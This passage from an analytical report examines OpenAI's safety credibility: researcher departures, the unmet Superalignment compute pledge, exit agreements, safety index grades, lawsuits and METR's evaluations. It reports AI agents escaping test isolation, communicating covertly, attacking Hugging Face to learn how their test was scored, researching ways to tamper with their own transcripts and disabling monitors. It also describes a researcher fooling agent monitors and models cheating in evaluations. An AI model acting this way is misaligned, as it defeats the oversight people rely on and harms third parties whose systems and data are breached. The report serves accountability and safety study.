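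| November | Lilian Weng, head of safety research | Wanted something new after almost seven years | Thinking Machines Lab |

Only Kokotajlo and Leike directly blamed OpenAI's handling of safety. Leike's criticism was the more damaging because he had run the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems. He said that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

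Schulman's statement is the best evidence on the other side. He wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. He was joining OpenAI's main rival and had no obvious reason to flatter his old employer.

Sutskever also left politely, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. His statement is weaker evidence than Schulman's, because in mid-May OpenAI's standard exit terms still barred former staff from criticising it.

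Kokotajlo also gave one of the few counts of safety staff, telling Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and now had about 16. The count leaves out staff who stop today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make a bioweapon, so a company's total safety staff could grow while this group shrank. It is also one man's estimate, made four months after he left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who resigned, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks.

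Altman has given an explanation for why so many safety researchers left. *The New Yorker* quoted him as saying that his "vibes" did not fit with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This at least supports the former staff's claim that they had a real disagreement with the company's leadership.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

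When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was one of the most concrete promises OpenAI has made to use its position at the frontier for safety research. The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it excluded any computing power OpenAI secured later.

OpenAI closed the team after ten months. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and press reports that month said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew's summary, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

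Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It had then promised the team 20 units over four years, or about four in the first ten months at an even pace. If *The New Yorker*'s percentages refer to the same total, the team got one or two units, a quarter to a half of that amount. That is a much smaller shortfall than "1% instead of 20%" suggests. If the percentages instead refer to OpenAI's computing power at the time, the comparison is harder because the company's supply was growing quickly.

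OpenAI closed the team with more than three years left on its promise of computing power. It might say that it always planned to deliver most of that power later, but it is not known to have published its own figure for how much it delivered or said whether other alignment researchers received the rest. Altman's general reply to Leike is the closest it has come to addressing the shortfall.

Even 1% of OpenAI's computing power was probably more than most university groups could get, so the team still gained something from being there. But the Charter's argument holds only if the company uses its advantage for safety when products compete for the same chips, and in this case the safety team apparently lost out to products.

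### The exit agreements

In the week Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, which suggests that he believed his criticism of the company.

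Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to do so, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed such clawbacks. He may not have read them closely, but the clause was more than a lawyer's oversight in the exit paperwork.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, and released them from their promises except where these were mutual. It also dropped the terms from its exit paperwork. Outsiders can infer very little from the silence of people who left before then, because OpenAI was in effect paying for it. Later silence is somewhat more informative, although former staff must still keep company secrets and some still hold shares whose sale OpenAI controls.

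Less than two weeks later, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, helped write the letter and discussed it in Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). The group wanted companies to drop non-disparagement terms and stop retaliating against people who raise concerns, and Bennett and Hudgins report that it also called for more openness about research. California's SB 53 later gave some AI employees whistleblower protection. The letter may have contributed to the law, since it gave legislators a well-documented case of a leading developer restricting what its staff could say.

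### Team closures and the exits of 2026

OpenAI closed two more teams after Superalignment. One was Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which it disbanded when he left in October 2024, moving the staff to other departments. Brundage wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He stayed on good enough terms with OpenAI that it offered to support his later work.

The Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI reassigned its seven employees and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson said they would do similar work in their new roles, and OpenAI described the change to Data Phoenix and others as a routine reorganisation. Because the team had only seven people, its closure probably mattered less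 than the loss of Superalignment. But OpenAI had now closed three teams with a mandate to think about long-term risks, none of which lasted more than about two years under its final name.

Achiam announced in July that he would leave on the 24th, after nearly nine years. He said that he had no particular reason and had been thinking about leaving for a long time. *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, reports that he had a short handover with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom OpenAI had hired to run its Strategic Futures team. Some commentators took the change to mean that OpenAI now valued political skill over safety research, though Achiam did not say so, and Ball's team also has to work with researchers.

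The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the same month. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The new executive's role replaced Heidecke's, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) lists all of these exits.

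OpenAI was losing many other executives that year. Three announced their departures in April, among them the heads of its video app and its science division, according to Fortune (2026). Fidji Simo stepped back from running AGI deployment to focus on her health, and by mid-August the company was losing its chief revenue officer and Brad Lightcap, its long-time chief operating officer. The safety departures look worse when listed without these, since some of the safety staff may have left for the same reasons as the other executives, such as a reorganisation before the company sells shares to the public.

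Merging safety with research could help safety staff affect how models are trained, instead of testing them at the end. Barkett and colleagues instead recommend giving safety staff a separate line of management and the power to delay a release without being overruled by people under pressure to ship. OpenAI has done better since the merger than their argument would predict, delaying GPT-6 Astra and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra within three months. But the Hugging Face break-in had already made caution much easier to defend, so these decisions don't show how the new structure would work without such an incident.

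### A resignation and three dismissals in October 2026

David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, explained in *The Atlantic* on 3 October why he had quit. Five days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) quotes his view that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". He argued that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents can act on their own, and that AI labs need layers of backup like those at nuclear power plants and busy airports. He thought new rules would not be enough because the problem was cultural. He later told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

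OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It found the cancelled model's problem in testing, the method Robinson thinks will stop working, so the cancellation doesn't refute him. His job gave him an unusually wide view of the company's safety work, and he directly saw the rushing from one launch to the next that he complains about.

Six days after the essay, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak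 said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and outside investigators don't need to know all of them. But the company gave no details, and staff who don't know what they may share will probably tell outside evaluators less than they are allowed to. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported that the three warned of such a "chilling" effect. OpenAI had fired two other safety researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, also said he had only shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback.

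The letter contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. It seeks to protect a culture in which people spoke freely and disagreed openly about safety, which implies that OpenAI had one until recently. This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account of 2024, unless the culture had improved in between or differed between teams.

### Sworn evidence in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman over its turn towards profit. The case reached trial in the spring of 2026, and some former and current staff testified under oath. The oath makes lying riskier, but witnesses can still misremember.

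Achiam testified for OpenAI that at a meeting in 2018 he asked Musk whether racing to build AGI at Tesla would sacrifice safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, later gave Achiam a golden donkey inscribed with a message to keep being a jackass for safety. The story suggests that in the year OpenAI published its Charter, a junior researcher could challenge a co-founder about racing and earn his colleagues' respect for it. It is better evidence about Musk and the early OpenAI than about how the company has behaved since.

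Sutskever's deposition, from October 2025, is more useful. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the board accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also admitted that much of it came from Murati and that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is. According to Sutskever, in the days after they fired Altman, directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders, who had left OpenAI in 2020, in charge of both companies. He opposed the merger, and it did not go ahead.

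Twelve former employees, including the researcher Steven Adler, also filed a brief in the case opposing the plan to end the nonprofit's control. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had used that control to recruit people who cared about the mission. Adler discusses the brief in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. The brief is an argument, not sworn evidence, but the former employees were describing why they themselves had joined.

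The court had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations, so no verdict could establish how well the company handled risk.

### Who stayed and who joined

According to 智东西, Boaz Barak, Noam Brown and Adrien Ecoffet are among the researchers who stayed at OpenAI and say they have taken on policy work, as the company tried to bring its research and policy staff closer together. OpenAI also kept hiring, recruiting Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead its preparedness work. Korbak and Balesni also joined recently. They led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought while still at the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

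These people had good reasons to choose OpenAI, including access to models in training and the chance to argue against a release before it is announced. The dismissals show the weakness of working from inside, because the company can end that access abruptly.

### Did the departures destroy influence or move it?

Most of the safety researchers who left kept working on the same problems, often in positions where OpenAI had to listen to them. Christiano founded the organisation whose evaluation team became METR, and later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes runs METR. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the British AI safety institute. Brundage founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and wrote the first safety framework, has had more influence than any of them.

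Only some of this is OpenAI's influence, since Christiano and Leike would probably have been leading alignment researchers wherever they had worked. But working at OpenAI taught its former staff how a leading lab operates and made people more willing to listen to them. Newspapers reported Kokotajlo's warnings partly because he had worked there. OpenAI's position at the frontier therefore made people pay more attention to AI risk, but often by making criticism of OpenAI more credible.

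Departing staff can also help other labs compete. Hao writes that after Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, he circulated a memo arguing for larger language models, and that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic created another strong competitor.

The damage inside OpenAI is harder to measure. The company was still able to delay Astra after nearly all of these people had left, but it lost those who argued with Altman most often, and their replacements have seen what happened to them.

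What former staff chose to do next bears on the Charter's claim. Leike and Schulman moved to another frontier developer, so they apparently still thought it worth working at one. Brundage and Kokotajlo decided they could do more from outside. Achiam came to share that view after nine years at the company. He wrote in his farewell message that people can work for the same mission outside a frontier lab now that the world has glimpsed what AI can do.

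## Ratings, polls and legal actions as measures of credibility

OpenAI has to persuade legislatures to pass laws and rivals to add safeguards, which works only if they believe what it tells them about its models and plans. Being at the frontier makes their trust more important, because outsiders can't examine most of its unreleased models. When the company warns that a coming system will be dangerous, or promises that it has one under control, lawmakers mostly have to take its word.

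In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, but the promise can slow a race only if rivals believe it. Many researchers doubted OpenAI's motives over GPT-2 and ignored its release policy.

Nobody measures this kind of credibility directly. Expert ratings are based on a company's conduct, while polls measure its reputation among the public, who may not have noticed that conduct and may think better or worse of the company than it deserves.

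### OpenAI's grades

The best-known rating of whole companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know best. The institute converts the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C), averages them within each of six areas, and then averages the six results.

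| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

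In the Future of Life Institute's first safety assessment of AI companies, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI, got D+ or lower, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025, OpenAI's grade had risen to C+.

The drop to a C in 2026 is less meaningful than it looks, because OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Suppose four experts graded each area. If one of them had marked OpenAI one step (about 0.3 points) higher in two areas, its overall score would have risen by 0.025, enough to keep its C+. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel.

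The last column covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the experts were harsh about every company's plans. Companies had scored Ds and Fs there in the previous edition, which reviewers found "kind of jarring", the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025). So OpenAI's second place means that it compares well with its competitors, but it doesn't mean that the experts thought it was safe.

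The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. It also found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute concluded that these companies' promises are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

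The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades leave out that summer's events. But the panel had already recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before, rather than after, using models widely inside the company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the index on 7 July. Two weeks later OpenAI admitted that unreleased models had escaped from its test systems.

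### Whose values the grades contain

The institute gives existential safety the same weight as current harms, such as poor privacy protection. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would probably give existential safety much less weight. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Even a careful company can't easily endorse that while trying to build superintelligence. Another indicator is whether the company filled in the institute's own survey.

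The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for work on AI risk, and the founder of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. It also can't check most company claims, so it assumes official reports are true. This is a problem for a measure of credibility, because a company that lied convincingly would get a better grade.

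Weighting the six areas differently would change the overall grades much more than the ranking. OpenAI's letter grade is at least as high as Google DeepMind's in every area. Anthropic scores highest in five areas. OpenAI scores highest in the sixth, risk assessment, because it runs a wide range of tests and uses outside testers. OpenAI would rank first only if testing counted for almost everything, and it is hard to find a weighting that would put it much below second.

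### What polls can and can't show

In a Verasight survey of 2,000 American adults on 21 to 23 April 2026, 18% had a favourable opinion of Altman and 28% had an unfavourable one (*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). The margin of error was 2.3 points, so opinion was clearly negative among those who had one. More than half had no view either way, as 24% were neutral and 31% didn't know who he was.

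Americans are also wary of AI in general, which makes it harder to tell how much of this is about OpenAI. In a February 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled that year, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement, so a fall in trust in OpenAI over the same period might only reflect the general mood.

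Comparing companies within one survey avoids part of this problem. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and several others, so OpenAI's own actions probably don't explain most of the change. But an AI company evidently doesn't have to have a wide gap, since Anthropic's was only one point in its first appearance in the poll (The Washington Times, 2026).

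A partisan gap matters for a company that wants Congress to pass a lasting law, because such a law usually needs votes from both parties. But the gap is weak evidence of whether either party believes OpenAI's statements on risk, and Republican voters' more favorable views have not protected the company from Republican officials.

### The 2025 restructuring

State attorneys general had unusual power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. It could not turn its business into a public benefit corporation if California or Delaware objected. In September 2025, after parents sued over a teenager's suicide, both attorneys general wrote that recent deaths had "rightly shaken the American public's confidence in OpenAI" (860 AM The Answer, *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*). Later that month, California's Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" after speaking with Altman (Insurance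 Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

The California Attorney General's Office let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October, on conditions set out in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the new company but has the sole right to appoint its directors. Those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

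The company must also publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. OpenAI has thus told a state government that it still follows the Charter, but Altman didn't mention it when he restated the company's principles six months later.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, called OpenAI "the world leader in the artificial intelligence industry" when she announced the result of her office's review of its recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). OpenAI's prominence probably made both offices push harder. In this case, being at the frontier gave officials a reason to influence OpenAI, rather than giving OpenAI influence over them.

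Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Some evidence has since come from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted.

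Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted that nobody has said which models the committee delayed, or why. It found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time board members, has any staff. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 RLHF paper, as the second director to serve only the nonprofit. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* points out that this left nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also on the company's board and met the state's deadline with about six weeks to spare. Still, Christiano is well placed to recognise a bad safety argument.

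### The word "safely"

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 filing, released in November 2025, it described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. It said, "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

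Gioino reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the change, said it would now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. But the agreement with California, not the tax form, binds the directors, and the new wording is close to that of the 2018 Charter. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's legal duties changed. It did more damage to the company's image, because the same edit removed the line about financial return while OpenAI was asking two states to trust it with a more conventional corporate structure.

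### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

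OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. There were earlier signs. According to Not For Private Gain, agents had been communicating since May, and on 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI was not running its monitors for reading models' reasoning on these tests, although it had been telling other developers for more than a year how valuable such monitoring was.

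OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, calling it "unprecedented" and later a possible "warning shot". It paused training, increased monitoring, tightened restrictions on internet access, published a detailed report on 26 August and brought in outside investigators. Anthropic and Meta have since confirmed that their models also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

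### From letters to lawsuits

In August a coalition of 15 Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served one at the end of September. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Because the FTC subpoenaed both companies, its action is poor evidence of distrust in OpenAI specifically.

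A separate group of cases concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. In June, Florida became the first state to sue, and eight more followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable, endangered children and misled people about its safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects these suits to an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, which suggests that the states were extending an existing campaign against technology companies. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls and other protections for young users. Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

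California's case, filed on 16 November, matters most for OpenAI's credibility because Bonta directly accuses the company of deceiving the public about how it controls dangerous models. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

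Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the other 50 or so and answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages, so no one outside the company can tell whether those incidents were trivial.

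OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has been open about its efforts to fix it (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

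The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made a narrower complaint under California's SB 53. It says OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments covering loss of control but released its Astra models without doing so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, not a regulator's finding, but it is easier to check than a claim about company culture.

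### Evidence in OpenAI's favour

Some of Bonta's best evidence came from OpenAI. He cites its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a paper it published a month later about more capable models being harder to supervise. A company that wanted only to look safe would not have published either. OpenAI should therefore get credit for publishing its failures, and also for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

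The lawsuit may discourage such admissions. If every published failure can be cited in a complaint, company lawyers will want to publish fewer. But Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so a company that responded by hiding more would be taking a larger legal risk.

OpenAI's recent models have also done well in at least one outside test. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how AI agents behave. It showed large differences between models, with downloadable ones doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). According to the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

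The result is encouraging, but Gray Swan is less independent of OpenAI than Whitehead's headline suggests. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan. That doesn't mean anyone adjusted the scores, and the gap between Astra and Grok is too wide for a small bias to explain. The smaller gap between Astra and Claude deserves more caution because Apollo found that the first Astra model was better than its predecessor at recognising tests.

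The outside assessors OpenAI chose in November could provide better evidence. OpenAI named them on the day California sued. It must have planned the programme earlier, but the timing will make it harder to persuade sceptics that the company acted voluntarily.

### Did distrust reduce OpenAI's influence?

The federal government kept working with OpenAI throughout. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, notes that the 15 states sent their demand about evidence on the same day the White House was pursuing voluntary cooperation. OpenAI signed the White House accord in September, two months after the break-in, and joined the commitments on auditors in December.

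Safety ratings seem to have had little to do with which companies took part in those commitments. The six companies included Meta, which was rated D+, and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, which was rated F. Officials need cooperation from the companies that build the most powerful systems, even if they have little trust in those companies.

The clearest change in OpenAI's credibility is in California. In the 2025 agreement, Attorney General Bonta stated that he was relying on OpenAI's representations and knew of nothing that contradicted them. He has since accused the company of deception, and thirteen months after the agreement he was asking a judge to control its conduct. OpenAI can still make its case to his office, because the agreement makes its senior staff available for quarterly meetings, but it can no longer assume he will believe them.

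The effect is harder to isolate in Congress. The sponsors of the three major proposals may have gone further than OpenAI's blueprint on blocking releases because they had stopped trusting developers to decide for themselves. But Anthropic had proposed a blocking power before the break-in became public, and Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents. The sponsors therefore had reasons to go further even if they trusted OpenAI as much as before.

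A fair test of whether the break-in reduced OpenAI's influence would need an official who took its advice before July 2026 and rejected similar advice afterwards because of the break-in. No such case is publicly known. OpenAI also had little influence to lose, since few lawmakers had followed its safety advice even when its reputation was better.

The break-in probably affected AI policy more than OpenAI's proposals did that year. It led to investigations in several states and gave supporters of mandatory testing their best example. Only a developer with very capable models could have caused it, so in a sense this influence came from being at the frontier. ChatGPT had a similar effect on the EU's AI Act, but this time lawmakers were reacting to a failure.

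## Organisations with influence but no frontier model, and the reverse

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has never built a leading one, to help explain the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's Charter says that policy and safety advocacy alone are not enough to deal with AGI's impact. If organisations like METR have changed how developers and governments handle AI risk, an organisation can influence safety without building a frontier model. Building one isn't enough to gain that influence if some companies have done so and changed very little.

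### Sorting the cases

In the table below, a developer has frontier or near-frontier status if its best model has been among the leaders or not far behind them. An organisation has clear safety influence if there is direct evidence that it changed how somebody else handles AI risk. Direct evidence means an acknowledgement, a law that adopts the organisation's practice, or a record of a fix, not just similar dates.

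| | Clear safety influence | Little traceable safety influence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier or near-frontier model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | xAI, Meta, DeepSeek |
| No such model | METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, the legislators and campaigners behind SB 53 | Most other groups that work on AI risk |

One sound entry in the bottom left, for organisations with influence but no frontier model, is enough to refute the strict reading of the Charter. The looser reading is that a frontier model improves the odds of influence, and testing it also requires counting the organisations in the bottom right, which have neither. Suppose 200 groups without a frontier model work on AI risk and ten of them have clear influence. That is 5%, compared with 50% (three of six) for the developers in the top row. A frontier model would then go with a tenfold better chance of influence, although it would be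 neither necessary nor sufficient.

Nobody has counted the groups that tried to gain influence and failed, so the odds of success are unknown. The Charter's supporters would also have to account for cost, because a frontier developer spends far more than a campaign group. A donor could fund many organisations like METR with the money needed for one such company.

### METR and the first safety frameworks

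METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. ARC Evals was the outside group that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. When Anthropic published the first safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader approach that had inspired the policy. The policy describes its commitments as in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

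This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by sharing the credit. But the company might have written something similar anyway. According to *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible*, Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. ARC Evals published its own account of the idea six months later.

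The idea then spread beyond companies that had worked with ARC Evals. In October 2023 the British government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling", which IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* called the most detailed available from an authoritative source. The term's similarity to ARC Evals' "responsible scaling" suggests that the idea came from there. Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and four more have since joined them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

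In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), ARC Evals wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and any changes to be neither rushed nor opaque. Zhu found that companies failed to announce most of their material changes, which suggests that they adopted the format of these policies more readily than the accountability.

METR needed little access to propose responsible scaling policies, but it needed a developer to be the first to adopt one. That developer didn't have to be the leader. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival.

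### METR inside the companies

METR's work in 2026 depended much more on access. Between February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down.

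A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to evade the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so a model that has to plan in writing would find them much harder to evade. Only a developer can invite someone to run such a test. METR has since tested OpenAI's monitoring systems too.

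METR has still criticised the companies that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the problem was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

But METR is open about the concessions it makes to keep the companies' goodwill. Any of the four could have left the February exercise silently before approving the release of its information, and all four could make redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies know that METR needs good relations with them to be invited back.

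The Hugging Face investigation had tighter limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose the period the team could investigate, and that period excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also let METR publish only 30 snippets of the models' raw reasoning.

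METR's team still learned things that OpenAI's critics and customers wanted to know. The agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI scored their test, and they had researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts. METR also changed OpenAI's conduct in a small way. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more data the second time, after METR complained that the records were incomplete.

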